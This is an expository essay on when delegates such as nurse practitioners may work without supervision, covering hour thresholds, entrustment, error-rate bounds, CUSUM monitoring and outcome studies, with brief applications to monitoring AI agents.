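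Such a limit works only if the agents can wait safely. An agent that pauses before sending a payment usually does little harm, but one that pauses halfway through moving a live database may leave customers unable to use it. When a pause could do harm, the agent should ask its questions before it begins, and the programmer should start the job only when she is free to help.

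## When a delegate may work independently

An independence threshold is a rule for deciding which delegates no longer need checking, so that supervisors can save time. For nurse practitioners, many American states count hours of practice. Training programmes for doctors also count cases, and some now ask supervisors to judge whether a trainee is ready for a particular task.

### Hours of practice

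In New York, a nurse practitioner with more than 3,600 hours of practice no longer needs a collaborating physician, a written agreement or written protocols. Before she reaches that point, *N.Y. Education Law Section 6902* (Public.Law) requires a physician to review her patients' records at least every three months. If she and the physician disagree about a treatment and their written agreement doesn't say how to settle it, the physician decides. The 3,600-hour rule is temporary, but in May 2026 the governor approved an extension to July 1, 2030, according to *New York Extends Nurse Practitioner Independent Practice Authority Through 2030* (Dermatology Times, 2026).

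*38th Annual APRN Legislative Update* (Phillips, 2026) lists state requirements ranging from 750 hours in Colorado to 6,240 in Arkansas. Some states with full practice authority require none.

| State | Hours before independence | Time needed at 2,080 hours a year | Other experience or references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | 750, for prescribing | About 4 months | Three years of clinical work as a nurse |
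| New York | More than 3,600 | About 21 months | None |
| Wisconsin | 3,840 | At least 24 months, by law | 3,840 hours as a registered nurse, over at least 24 months |
| Arkansas | 6,240 | 3 years | Two letters of recommendation |

States count these hours differently. Under Public.Law's *C.R.S. Section 12-255-112*, Colorado counts only time in a prescribing mentorship with a physician or an experienced advanced practice nurse, who must then attest that the NP completed it successfully. An NP who takes more than three years, or who fails to show competence to the nursing board, loses her provisional right to prescribe. Arkansas counts all practice under an agreement with a physician, and the physician only has to give the number of hours in an affidavit, according to the Arkansas State Board of Nursing's *Full Independent Practice Credentialing Committee* (2026). Still, both states generally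 require national certification, and NPs in Arkansas are unlikely to need eight times as long to become safe.

Politics and the job market explain some of the differences. Colorado required 3,600 hours from 2010, but physicians doubted they could supervise for so long, and new graduates struggled to find work. The University of Colorado College of Nursing's *CU Faculty, Alumni Impact Practice Requirements in Colorado* (2015) describes a survey in which 60% to 70% of advanced practice nurses and students said they planned to leave the state. The legislature cut the requirement to 1,000 hours in 2015, and it has since fallen to 750. The college supported the cut, so it isn't a neutral source, but Phillips received reports of similar obstacles from nine states, including a shortage of supervisors and the fees they charge.

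Elsewhere, bargaining raised the number. Wisconsin's governor vetoed bills in 2022 and 2024, then signed a new version in August 2025, after it added a longer period of supervision and other limits and the state medical society dropped its opposition (Reynolds, *Wisconsin lets APRNs practice without physicians*, 2026). New Jersey's 5,000-hour law began as a bill requiring 24 months or 2,400 hours (BillTrack50, *S2996*, 2026). The bill also covered nurse anesthetists until anesthesiologists lobbied to remove them, as the American Society of Anesthesiologists (2026) reports. We can't learn from any of these changes how many hours an NP needs before her error rate is acceptably low.

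The Nurse Practitioner Roundtable (2019), a group of NPs' own organisations, argues that graduates are ready to practise and need no further supervised hours. Physicians' groups disagree. Research on newly licensed nurses suggests that the content of the hours matters. In NCSBN's *Transition to Practice Study Results*, new nurses did better in structured programmes with trained mentors and time for feedback. Some of the results relied on nurses' own reports of their errors, and the nurses weren't NPs. Even so, an hours rule treats a year with an attentive mentor the same as a year with a physician who never calls, although the year with the mentor is probably more useful.

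### Case counts

A case count measures surgical experience more directly than hours do, since a trainee can spend a thousand hours in a hospital without removing a gallbladder. Surgical training has long required a minimum number of operations, and in the late 2010s the ACGME raised its minimum for general surgery from 750 major operations to 850. A resident who reaches the minimum isn't necessarily competent, so her programme must still decide whether she is ready to practise alone.

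The number of procedures a trainee has done can be a misleading measure of competence. Gastroenterology trainees usually had to complete 140 supervised colonoscopies before working independently. But when Spier and colleagues followed a group of trainees, it took 500 colonoscopies before all of them succeeded 90% of the time, as ten Cate and Taylor report in *The recommended description of an entrustable professional activity*.

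It is hard to set a single number of procedures after which trainees may work unsupervised, because they learn at different speeds. Suppose three trainees reach a 90% success rate at completing colonoscopies after 150, 250 and 500 procedures. A threshold of 250 keeps the fastest under supervision for 100 procedures longer than necessary and releases the slowest 250 procedures too early. Raising the threshold to 500 protects the slowest trainee's patients, but the fastest is then supervised for 350 more procedures than necessary. Completing the examination is also only part of competence, because a trainee can finish it and still miss a polyp.

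The same problem affects whole training programmes. *Competency-Based Health Professions Education in Evolution* finds broad evidence that some graduates in medicine and nursing are unprepared to work unsupervised, while others become competent early and would benefit from more autonomy. One response, called "Promotion in Place", has someone decide which residents qualify early and lets them practise as graduates in a sheltered setting until their normal graduation date.

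### Entrusting one activity at a time

In 2005, Olle ten Cate, a medical education researcher at Utrecht, proposed a way to decide when a trainee may work unsupervised. He divides a profession into entrustable professional activities. Each is a unit of clinical work, such as managing patients with cataract, that a supervisor can hand over once the trainee has shown she can do it alone. "Communication skills" doesn't qualify because it describes a person rather than a piece of work. A full description of an activity gives its limits, what could go wrong, the evidence needed before entrustment, and how long entrustment lasts if the trainee doesn't practice.

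For each activity, a trainee moves through five levels of supervision. Ten Cate and Taylor illustrate this with a sample record for an imaginary trainee called Jones. The record doesn't name the activities, but suppose one of them is admitting acutely ill patients:

| Level | What the trainee may do | When Jones reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Watch | Start of year 1 |
| 2 | Do the activity with a supervisor in the room | Middle of year 1 |
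| 3 | Do it with a supervisor outside the room but quickly available | Start of year 3 |
| 4 | Do it unsupervised, or with only distant supervision | Middle of year 3 |
| 5 | Supervise more junior trainees doing it | Middle of year 4 |

For 18 months, a supervisor is in the room while Jones examines each new patient. At the start of her third year, she begins seeing patients alone and calls if she needs help. Six months later, she can admit a patient at night without anyone checking until morning. By the end of her training, junior doctors call her for help.

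Jones progresses at different rates in different activities. At the start of year 3, she reaches level 3 for admissions and is at levels 2, 4 and 5 for three other activities. She still needs someone in the room for the activity at level 2, and she already supervises others in the one at level 5. A rule based on hours would give her the same level of independence in all four.

Supervisors consider more than Jones's skill when deciding whether to move her up a level. Ten Cate's *Entrustment as Assessment* (2016) names four conditions for trust: ability, integrity, reliability and humility. Integrity includes telling the truth about what she did and didn't check. Reliability means that she works carefully every time, including at the end of a long shift. Humility means that she knows her limits and asks for help. Supervisors can explore it by asking her, "What will you do when you don't know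 what to do?" Humility matters most at level 3, where a supervisor may hear about a problem only if Jones calls.

A single supervisor can decide about one patient on the spot, for example by letting Jones admit someone who seems stable and reviewing the case in the morning. A committee should make the lasting decision to let her admit such patients alone, using several kinds of evidence, such as direct observation, case discussions and reports from colleagues. At Utrecht's medical school, students need two satisfactory observations and two satisfactory discussions before they can do most smaller activities under indirect supervision. Ten Cate and Taylor think such numbers should guide a committee but not replace its judgement. They have seen programmes calculate competence from the numbers alone, which harmed both learning and the decisions.

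Entrustment can also lapse. If a doctor stops doing an activity for long enough, she should either drop it or work under supervision again until she has regained trust. The period depends on the activity, since some skills need weekly or monthly practice and others may last a few years without it. A training programme can recommend an expiry date but can't enforce one after the doctor leaves. Rules based on hours of practice rarely deal with lapses. Arkansas renews an NP's independence every three years if she applies, pays $50 and holds a licence in good standing, but it sets no minimum for recent practice. Florida comes closer by counting only hours from the past five years towards its 3,000-hour threshold.

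### Whether supervisors apply the same standard

One weakness of relying on judged competence is that judges differ. *Minimum Supervision Levels for Graduation and Practice* (2026) reports a survey that asked 54 directors of American training programmes in children's gastroenterology how much supervision a trainee could still need and be allowed to graduate. For liver, biliary and pancreas disorders, about half would accept only trainees who needed little or no supervision, while the rest would accept trainees who needed more.

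Most directors didn't require trainees to be able to work fully unsupervised in any of the specialty's five main activities, and they set much the same standard for specialists already in practice. Some said they would graduate a trainee who fell below their own stated minimum. This leniency is partly harmless, since even an experienced specialist should discuss an unusual case with a colleague. But doctors judged "ready to graduate" can differ considerably between hospitals.

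The survey dates from 2017, when many of the directors weren't using these activities to assess trainees. It asked about standards in general and didn't have two supervisors rate the same trainee, so it can't show how reliable the ratings are. Disagreement will matter more from 2028, when entrustment becomes part of deciding who may take the certification exams in American pediatric subspecialties.

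Supervisors may also be too lenient. Ten Cate and Taylor note that programmes tend to promote struggling trainees when the evidence for holding them back is thin. This burden of proof is wrong for patients, because weak evidence against trainees is a poor reason to trust them.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a supervisor has reviewed n of a delegate's cases and found no errors. If the delegate errs in a share p of cases, and errors in different cases are independent, the chance of such a clean record is

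(1 − p)^n

The higher the error rate, the less likely a long clean record becomes. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, this is close to

3 / n

once n is more than about 30. After 100 clean cases, the bound is therefore 3%. The delegate may be far better than that, but someone who errs in 3% of cases would still have about a 5% chance of getting through 100 without a mistake.

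The calculation assumes that the reviewer notices every error. If she notices only a share d of them, the bound rises to about 3 / (n × d):

| Reviewed cases with no error found | Upper bound if the reviewer notices every error | Upper bound if she notices half |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 28% |
| 100 | 3% | 6% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% |

The earlier example assumed a $20 review, a $5,000 error and a reviewer who caught half of all errors. Under those assumptions, review cost more than it saved once the error rate fell below 0.8%. Showing that a delegate's error rate was that low would take 750 cases in which that reviewer found no errors, or 375 with a reviewer who caught every error.

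When New Jersey's legislature loosened its rules for advanced practice nurses, it relied on a finding that nobody had reported an adverse incident involving those who worked without restrictions during the pandemic waiver (*Senate Committee Substitute for Senate, No. 2996*, 2026). If 7,000 nurses had each seen only 1,000 patients in that time, and someone had checked every visit and noticed every incident, the upper bound on the incident rate would be less than one per two million visits. No group of clinicians, including physicians, is likely to be that safe. More likely, incidents occurred and nobody reported them as such, so the record is weak evidence of how safe the nurses were.

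For the bound to hold, future cases also have to resemble the reviewed ones. If only 10 of 250 clean cases involved patients with kidney failure, the bound for those patients is 26%, not 1.2%. Supervisors make this problem worse when they sensibly give new delegates the easier cases. Ten Cate and Taylor give the example of an obstetric trainee who handles complex deliveries alone at a general hospital but may need supervision again after moving to a referral centre, where the patients are sicker.

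Finally, the delegate must perform as well after review stops as before. She may take less care when nobody will read her notes. Even if she doesn't, her good record may be partly due to her supervisor's help. If an NP called a physician about her 20 hardest cases, her clean record doesn't show how she would have done without the calls. A supervisor could count only the cases she handled without advice, but those would mostly be easy ones.

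A rule that requires a perfect record will often fail delegates who are good enough. To show an error rate below 1%, a delegate needs 300 cases without an error. One whose true error rate is 0.5%, half the permitted rate, has a 22% chance of achieving this. Allowing one error in about 475 cases gives the same assurance and raises her chance of passing to 31%. Better still, she could keep adding cases to her record until there is enough evidence, provided that the rule doesn't let a poor delegate restart the count after every mistake until she passes by luck.

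### Naming the task and the error rate

These calculations suggest that a threshold should specify a task and an acceptable error rate. "Safe after 3,600 hours" specifies neither. Suppose an NP in New York sees two patients an hour, or 7,200 before she becomes independent. If one visit in 20 includes renewing a blood pressure drug and one in 500 includes starting warfarin, she will have done 360 renewals and about 14 warfarin starts. Even if a physician had reviewed all these decisions perfectly and found no errors, the upper bound on her error rate would be 0.8% for the renewals and 19% for warfarin. She might reasonably renew blood pressure drugs alone long before 3,600 hours and still have a physician check her warfarin prescriptions after that point.

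The acceptable error rate should depend on how much harm an error does. If an error with warfarin cost $500,000 instead of $5,000, and the other figures stayed the same, review would be worthwhile until the error rate fell below 0.008%. Showing that the rate was that low would take 75,000 reviews without an error, which no clinician will accumulate for one drug. For rare, disastrous errors, then, a delegate's own record can't justify ending supervision. The decision has to rest partly on other evidence, such as whether she understands the dangers and recognises when a case is beyond her ability. This is a good reason for ten Cate's committees to consider more than error rates, even though their judgements vary.

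An AI agent could complete 3,000 cases in a day, but a person or a reliable automatic check would still have to review them, and a model update could make the agent's track record obsolete. In Utah's AI prescribing pilots, patient counts determine when physicians may review less.

### The case for counting hours

A rule based on tasks and error rates is harder to run than one based on hours. Someone has to define the tasks, decide what counts as an error, review enough cases and keep records for every NP in the state. A nursing board can verify hours from paperwork. In Arkansas, for instance, if an applicant can't get an affidavit because her physician has died or moved away, the board can accept records of employment or Medicare payments instead.

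Hours are also hard to manipulate. A delegate who needs 300 clean cases has a reason to choose easy patients and keep quiet about mistakes. A supervisor who likes her may overlook mistakes. If the supervisor depends on her monthly fee, he has a reason to look for them to prolong the supervision. Colorado reduces this last risk by forbidding mentors to demand payment as a condition of the mentorship, though they may ask to be reimbursed for their time. Under an hours rule, the physician attests to a number that payroll records can confirm, so a grudge or a fee has less influence.

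This advantage depends on someone checking. In a fact sheet on states with such rules, the California Health Care Foundation (2019) found three that didn't require a supervising physician or NP to sign for the hours. Four let NPs become independent without submitting anything to the board.

Hours can also be a sensible minimum. Ten Cate and Taylor accept that a programme may require some experience before it considers entrusting someone, as long as nobody assumes that the experience proves competence. Colorado's rule partly works this way, since the mentor must attest to success as well as time. A clinic could go further in its own policy. It might let an NP renew blood pressure drugs without review after six months, provided a reviewer had checked 375 randomly chosen renewals and found no errors. The clinic would first test the reviewer with planted mistakes, and if she caught only half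 of them, it would need 750 renewals instead.

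## Monitoring after independence, and taking it away

A clinician who was safe when her supervisor stopped checking her work may not stay safe. She may fall ill, get out of practice at a procedure or start seeing sicker patients. Hospitals therefore keep monitoring clinicians who work independently and can withdraw permission for some or all of their work.

### Ongoing and focused evaluation

The Joint Commission (2025), which accredits American hospitals, requires two kinds of evaluation for clinicians with hospital privileges, including senior surgeons. One, ongoing professional practice evaluation, is a regular review of each clinician's results. According to StatPearls, a medical reference work, it must happen more than once a year. Each department chooses what data to collect, and the hospital must use the data in deciding whether to continue, limit or revoke a privilege. Privileges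 must be renewed at least every three years.

A focused professional practice evaluation is a closer, time-limited review of how one clinician does particular work. Every new privilege starts with one. Neither board certification nor a good reputation exempts anyone, according to Vargas in *Joint Commission Update 2026*. A hospital also starts one when a single incident or a trend suggests that a clinician may be unsafe, and it must define these triggers in advance.

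Many hospitals do ongoing evaluation badly. Vargas, who works for the Joint Commission, lists the ten medical staff requirements that hospitals most often failed in 2025, and three of the top four concern ongoing evaluation. Some hospitals renewed clinicians' privileges without any data on them. Others relied on the department chief's opinion, or used the same measures for everyone, such as how promptly clinicians completed their records, which doesn't show whether a radiologist is missing tumours.

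### From a warning sign to a lost privilege

Suppose a hospital's trigger for a focused evaluation is three injuries to the nerve that controls the vocal cords within 50 thyroid operations, and one surgeon reaches it. The head of surgery opens the evaluation. A colleague reads the records of the three operations and then proctors the surgeon's next ten. If he finds nothing wrong, she returns to ordinary monitoring. If her technique is poor, the hospital might require retraining, or let her operate on thyroids only with a second surgeon present. If that doesn't work, the hospital can revoke her privilege for thyroid surgery and leave her other privileges alone.

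She can contest the decision, because the Joint Commission requires hospitals to offer a hearing before a committee that includes impartial peers, and a way to appeal. The stakes are high because a clinician who has involuntarily lost a privilege usually can't get fast-track approval for privileges at another hospital.

The Joint Commission's *Focused Professional Practice Evaluation (FPPE)* applies the same process to clinics and practices that a hospital owns. But a nurse practitioner who opens her own practice has no hospital colleagues to evaluate her, so regular monitoring may end when her supervision does.

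### A running score

A trigger of three injuries in 50 operations is easy to understand, but it ignores how the evidence builds up from case to case. The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, keeps a running score S that starts at zero. After each case, the hospital updates it:

S = max(0, S + w)

The weight w is positive for an error and slightly negative for a success. Cordier, Prieur and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*, explain how to calculate it from an acceptable error rate and an unacceptable one. If these are 2% and 4%, the weights are

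- for an error, ln(0.04 / 0.02) = +0.69
- for a success, ln(0.96 / 0.98) = −0.02

An error counts for a lot because it is twice as likely from a clinician who errs 4% of the time as from one who errs 2% of the time. A success is almost equally likely from either, so it takes about 34 successes to cancel one error.

Suppose the alarm is set at 3. Four errors in a row bring the score to 2.77, and a fifth brings it to 3.47 and sets off the alarm. Any five errors within 27 cases are enough, even if they aren't consecutive.

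The CUSUM score can't fall below zero, so a clinician can't build up credit. A simpler chart adds up the difference between expected and actual deaths, so a long good run can hide a later bad one. *Debate* (Steiner and Woodall, 2016) compares the two charts on simulated surgeons with a 10% death rate, each of whom lost six patients in a row just before the hundredth. At patient 100, every CUSUM was above its alarm level, compared with 32% of the simpler charts.

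A lower alarm level catches problems sooner but also produces more false alarms. For the 2% and 4% rates, the averages are roughly:

| Alarm level | Consecutive errors that set it off | Cases before a false alarm, at a 2% error rate | Cases before a true alarm, at a 4% error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1,000 | 170 |
| 3 | 5 | 3,400 | 290 |
| 4 | 6 | 10,000 | 410 |

A hospital with 100 clinicians who each treat 200 patients a year would have about 20 false alarms a year at level 2, six at level 3 and two at level 4. But at level 3, a clinician whose error rate had doubled would work for about 17 months before the alarm went off. She would make about 12 errors in that time, six more than at the acceptable rate.

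The hospital must also decide how large a deterioration to look for, and a wrong choice can delay detection, according to *CGR-CUSUM*. Small deteriorations are hard to detect even when the chart is designed for them. When Steiner and Woodall raised the simulated death rate from 10% to 12.5%, only 12% of charts were above the alarm level 100 patients later. Designing the chart for exactly that rise would have increased the share to 15%.

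### Surgeons' charts and what followed

Cordier and colleagues show one thyroid surgeon's chart, based on injuries to the vocal cord nerve. The score crossed the alarm level at the 57th operation and, after a reset, again at the 192nd. The surgeon's results may have worsened well before each alarm. The last time the score was at zero gives one estimate of when the decline began.

Whether a monitoring chart flags a surgeon can depend on what the chart treats as normal. *Development of a Charting Method to Monitor the Individual Performance of Surgeons* tracked how long early-career surgeons took to perform thyroid operations. A conventional chart that adjusted for differences between patients never flagged one of the surgeons. The study's own chart, designed for surgeons at the start of their careers, flagged the same surgeon four times, at operations 52, 70, 124 and 134.

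Two large randomised trials tested whether monitoring helps patients. Both used control charts to track groups of operations rather than individual surgeons. Duclos, Chollet and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of monitoring surgical outcomes using control charts*, randomly assigned 40 French surgical departments to receive quarterly charts or carry on as usual. In each department with charts, a surgeon and a colleague led meetings about the results, kept a log of changes and drew up an improvement plan. The share of patients who died or had another major adverse event fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the other departments (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 1.4), or about one fewer such patient in every 114.

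The other trial found no such benefit. Baker, Ilieş and colleagues (2021), in *Early Recognition and Response to Increases in Surgical Site Infections (SSI)*, introduced charts in stages at 29 American community hospitals and followed 237,704 procedures. The charts led to 104 formal investigations of rising infection rates, compared with 25 under traditional surveillance. But there were 0.87 infections per 100 procedures with the charts and 0.79 without, a difference that could easily be chance. The investigators did find problems to fix, with at least two lapses in recommended practice in 90% of the infections they analysed.

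The French departments may have done better because they had people assigned to make changes. This explanation is only plausible, because the trials also measured different outcomes. The French departments that followed the programme most closely improved the most, but they may have been better run to begin with.

### The Bristol heart surgery deaths

From the late 1980s, the Bristol Royal Infirmary in England had enough information to raise questions about how many babies were dying after heart surgery. According to the BRI Inquiry's *Final Report Summary*, the death rate for open-heart surgery on children under one was roughly double the rate at other English centres in five of the seven years from 1988 to 1994. Between 1991 and 1995, 30 to 35 more of these children died than expected in a typical unit.

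The inquiry described Bristol as "awash with data". The clinicians recorded their operations and deaths, circulated reports and met to discuss the results. They also sent figures to a national register, which sent back national totals for comparison. The anaesthetist Stephen Bolsin had his own analysis by early 1993. The numbers were small, but he said they pointed to a potentially significant gap between Bristol and the national average, according to the BRI Inquiry's *Concerns 1993*.

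Nobody outside the hospital had a clear duty to act on any of this. The national advisory group for specialist services thought the health authorities or the Royal College of Surgeons monitored quality, while the college thought the advisory group or the hospital trust did. Inside the trust, staff got the message that they should not bring problems to the chief executive, and people who raised concerns struggled to get anyone to listen.

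A CUSUM chart could have made the problem harder to dismiss. If the expected death rate were 10% and the true rate 20%, a chart designed to detect that doubling, with an alarm threshold of 3, would signal after about 50 operations on average. These rates are only illustrative, but they show that a doubling in such a common outcome can be detected without waiting years. An alarm would still have achieved little unless someone was required to respond to it.

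### Objections to scoring clinicians

Many clinicians treat too few patients for the method to work quickly. One digestive surgeon in Cordier and colleagues' study did 145 operations in 14 months. At that pace, with the alarm set at 3, it would take more than two years to detect a doubling of the error rate from 2% to 4%. The investigators tracked a much more common outcome, death or a serious complication, which affected 19% of patients across all 45 surgeons. That speeds up detection, but some of those complications may have had little to do with the surgeon. The Joint Commission lets hospitals supplement limited data with results from another hospital where the clinician holds the same privileges.

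Surgeons also object that their patients are sicker than other people's. A risk-adjusted CUSUM accounts for this by adjusting the weights to each patient's expected risk. If the chart is designed to detect a doubling in the odds of death, the death of a patient with a 1% expected risk adds 0.68 to the score, while the death of one with a 30% risk adds 0.43. If the patients survive, the score falls by 0.01 for the first and 0.26 for the second, so a surgeon gets much more credit for saving a very sick patient.

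This works only if the estimates of risk are good. Routine hospital data don't fully capture differences between patients, as Cordier, Le Thien and colleagues (2024) note in *A time-adjusted control chart for monitoring surgical outcome variations*. But clinicians can also use this objection as an excuse. Some at Bristol blamed their results on sicker patients, but the inquiry found that this did not explain the difference.

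Poor estimates of risk give surgeons a reason to avoid hard cases. Suppose the hospital's model gives a patient a 10% risk of death, but the surgeon can see that the risk is 30%. Each operation on such a patient would raise her score by an average of 0.11, even if nobody could have done better, while turning the patient away would not change it. A hospital can reduce this pressure by treating an alarm as a reason to investigate, not as a verdict. It can also track the patients she declines.

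Finally, an error counts only if someone records it. If colleagues report half of a clinician's errors, a true rate of 4% looks like 2%, and her performance appears acceptable on the chart. The Joint Commission requires hospitals to let staff report failures without fear of retaliation, but a colleague may still hesitate when a report could lead to someone losing a privilege. Much of this problem can be avoided by tracking outcomes that don't depend on anyone's willingness to report, such as deaths and repeat operations. The French trial took its outcomes from a national database that hospitals use for payment.

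### Returning an agent's task to closer supervision

The same method can monitor an AI agent if someone can score its results. Suppose an agent pays 3,000 invoices a day for a company without asking for approval, and a payment counts as an error if the amount or the recipient is wrong. If the company checked every payment, a rise in the error rate from 2% to 4% would set off an alarm at level 3 after about 290 payments, or a little over two hours if the agent runs around the clock. If staff checked a random 100 payments a day, the alarm would take about three days. By then, the agent would have made nearly 9,000 payments, about 350 of them wrong. The delay would be longer if errors were found only when suppliers complained a month later.

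The company should set the alarm level before the agent starts and control who can change it. The Joint Commission similarly requires hospital policy to specify who may set, change or switch off the alarms on medical equipment. Without such a rule, a manager who depends on the agent's output could raise the level from 3 to 4 after a bad week.

Someone also needs the authority to make the agent ask for approval again. That person can act faster than a hospital could, restricting the agent at once and investigating afterwards, because an agent has no career to protect and no right to a hearing. As with a surgeon's privileges, the restriction can cover a single task. For example, the agent might need approval to pay invoices but still be allowed to file them.

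The harder problem is finding people to do the checking. At one minute each, approving 3,000 invoices a day takes 50 hours of work. If the company has already cut the staff who used to do this, the person with authority to take away the agent's independence may be reluctant to use it. The company therefore needs a fallback its staff can handle, such as paying only urgent invoices until it has fixed the agent. It can then treat the repaired agent like a clinician with a new privilege, and check its work closely before letting it pay invoices alone again.

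## Patient outcomes when supervision is reduced

Whether delegates treat patients as well as physicians do is a separate question from whether supervision improves the delegates' care, though people who argue about supervision often merge the two. Suppose nurse practitioners (NPs) miss 4% of cases of a serious illness and physicians miss 3%. If the physicians supervise by signing charts unread, the NPs will still miss 4%. Now suppose both miss 3%. Supervision could still lower the NPs' rate to 2%, because a second person may notice what the first overlooked. Evidence about how NPs compare with physicians therefore doesn't show what supervision adds.

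### Nurses and doctors in primary care

In 2000, Mundinger and colleagues published a trial that randomly assigned 1,316 patients to primary care from either independent nurse practitioners (NPs) or physicians. They found no significant differences in patients' health or use of services, according to FPM's *NPs rival MDs in primary care, says study* (2000). Over six months, symptoms of asthma, diabetes and high blood pressure improved about equally in both groups.

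Harold Sox, an internist, wrote in an accompanying editorial that the evidence that the two professions are interchangeable was "far from convincing". The AMA objected to the trial's "narrow population", which California Healthline's *JAMA* describes as mostly healthy, middle-aged Hispanic women. The trial was also too small to provide much evidence about rare harms. If 1% of the physicians' patients had come to serious harm in six months, a 20% higher rate among the NPs' patients would have meant only one or two more cases.

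Combining trials helps with this problem. Laurant, van der Biezen and colleagues (2018), in *Nurses as substitutes for doctors in primary care*, reviewed 18 randomised trials for Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence. Eight of the trials, with 36,529 patients, recorded deaths. About 4.8 of every 1,000 patients died under nurses' care and 6.3 under doctors' care, a relative risk of 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.57 to 1.03). The reviewers had low confidence in this result, partly because the trials varied. They were more confident that nurses' patients had slightly lower blood pressure, by 3.7 points on the upper reading, and similar diabetes control. Nurses also probably spent longer with each patient, which may partly explain their results.

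The reviewers rated Mundinger's trial at high risk of bias because more than a fifth of its patients were lost to follow-up and some patients may have seen clinicians from the other group. But the review's results changed little when the reviewers left out the weakest trials.

The review provides stronger evidence for nurses' competence in primary care than for their full independence. In many of the trials, nurses could ask a doctor for advice, so some of their good results may have depended on help that a nurse practitioner working alone wouldn't have. None of the trials compared nurses who could call a doctor with nurses who couldn't. Only three of the trials took place in the United States, and the nurses' level of training was often unclear.

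Larger American studies have also found similar results for physicians and NPs in primary care. NEJM Journal Watch summarises one of 368,000 veterans taking diabetes drugs. Average blood sugar and blood pressure were much the same whether the patient's usual clinician was a physician, an NP or a PA. Another study looked at 806,434 patients whom veterans' clinics reassigned to a new physician or an NP after their physician left. Those who moved to NPs had similar costs and outcomes and fewer hospital stays, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that favours NP independence.

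### NPs in veterans' emergency departments

NPs did less well in a study of emergency care. In December 2016, the Veterans Health Administration (VHA), the federal health system for veterans, let its NPs practise without physician supervision, even in states that require it. *The Productivity of Professions* (Chan and Chen, 2022) compared NPs with physicians over the next three years. The main sample covered about 1.1 million daytime visits to 44 emergency departments, with 156 NPs and 1,348 physicians. The *American Economic Review* published the study in 2026.

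The departments tended to give NPs the healthier patients, which biases a simple comparison in the NPs' favour. The NPs' patients stayed for 120 minutes on average, compared with 175 for the physicians' patients, and their care cost $813 instead of $978. They also had fewer preventable hospitalisations, meaning admissions for conditions that good care outside hospital can often control, in the next 30 days (0.8% against 1.4%).

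Chan and Chen avoided this problem by using the staff roster. Departments set their rosters months ahead, without knowing who would fall ill on a given day. They compared visits to the same department at similar times of the year, week and day, when different numbers of NPs happened to be working. The patients were alike, but more of them saw an NP on days when more NPs were working.

Suppose one extra NP raises the share of patients who see an NP by 20 percentage points, and the average stay for all patients rises by 2%. If the extra NP affects only those 20 in every 100 patients, their stays must have become 10% longer. Chan and Chen used a more elaborate version of this calculation. Their estimates barely changed when they adjusted for any combination of eight sets of patient characteristics, which suggests that the patients were comparable.

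By this method, NPs did worse on average. Their patients stayed about 18 minutes (11%) longer, and emergency care cost $66 (7%) more. The rate of preventable hospitalisations was 0.25 percentage points higher, or one extra for every 400 patients, an increase equal to 20% of the average rate. The investigators found no clear difference in deaths but couldn't rule one out. The confidence interval ran from 0.34 percentage points fewer deaths to 0.11 more, in a population where about 1.2% died within 30 days.

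The gap depended on how sick the patients were:

| Patients | Length of stay under NPs | Cost of emergency care | Preventable hospitalisations within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 11% longer | 7% higher | 0.25 percentage points more |
| Most complex quarter | 28% longer | 12% higher | No significant difference |
| Most severe 5% of conditions | 99% longer | 25% higher | 3 percentage points fewer |

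The last column shows the opposite pattern from the others. For the most severely ill patients, NPs' rate of hospital admission during the first visit was 26 percentage points higher, which may have prevented later admissions. NPs used more time and money on the hardest cases, but the extra preventable hospitalisations were among the simpler ones. If physicians checked only NPs' most complex patients, they might therefore miss many cases where a check could help.

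NPs also requested 11% more consultations than physicians did, usually with specialists, and 8% more CT scans. They prescribed antibiotics more readily and opioids less readily. Prescribing antibiotics more readily can be sensible when a clinician is less sure of a diagnosis, since an unnecessary antibiotic usually does less harm than an untreated infection. Even so, more of the NPs' patients returned with infections.

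When Chan and Chen compared NPs and physicians who had each seen about 108 more patients with the same diagnosis, the difference in length of stay was roughly half as large, but the difference in preventable hospitalisations did not shrink. This matters for setting an independence threshold, because a delegate can become faster with practice without making fewer serious errors.

### Overlap between the professions

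Costs differ widely among clinicians in the same profession. Chan and Chen ranked individual clinicians by how much their patients cost, counting emergency care, admissions and later preventable hospitalisations. In either profession, a clinician at the 75th percentile cost about $900,000 more a year than one at the 25th, around three times the average difference between an NP and a physician. A randomly chosen NP would cost less than a randomly chosen physician 38% of the time, compared with 50% if the professions did not differ.

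By this measure of spending, a law that requires any physician to supervise any NP will therefore often put the weaker clinician in charge of the stronger one, though a clinician whose care costs less isn't necessarily safer. Chan and Chen also found that, within each profession, a clinician's performance had little to do with their pay or the difficulty of their assigned cases. Departments seem to have relied more on job titles than on individual ability.

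On average, NPs' lower pay did not offset the cost of the extra care they used. Chan and Chen estimate that moving a quarter of the VHA's emergency patients from physicians to NPs would add $197 million a year to the cost of care, though the confidence interval runs from a saving of $16 million to a cost of $411 million. Because NPs earn about half as much as physicians, the net cost would be $129 million. If the departments gave NPs only the least complex quarter of patients, the net cost would fall to $29 million.

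### Objections from nursing organisations

Nursing organisations criticised the study when it appeared as a working paper. AANP, the NPs' association, thought 156 NPs were too few to represent all those in emergency care (Brooks, 2023, *Organizations Take Issue with Data Regarding Nurse Practitioner Care in the ED*). Brooks also wrote, wrongly, that they all worked in a single department. Chan and Chen later widened the sample to 110 departments, 491 NPs and 2.2 million visits, and got similar results. This answers much of the objection about numbers, but it doesn't show that the results hold outside the VHA, whose patients were 91% male and whose NPs were about eight years older than emergency NPs elsewhere.

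Wesley Davis, then president of the emergency NPs' academy, said that the paper's unadjusted data did not support its conclusions. The raw figures do favour NPs, but NPs saw healthier patients. When Chan and Chen adjusted for the patient differences they could measure, the NPs' cost advantage shrank by two-thirds, and unmeasured differences could account for the rest. Davis also noted that the paper had not been peer reviewed, but it has been since.

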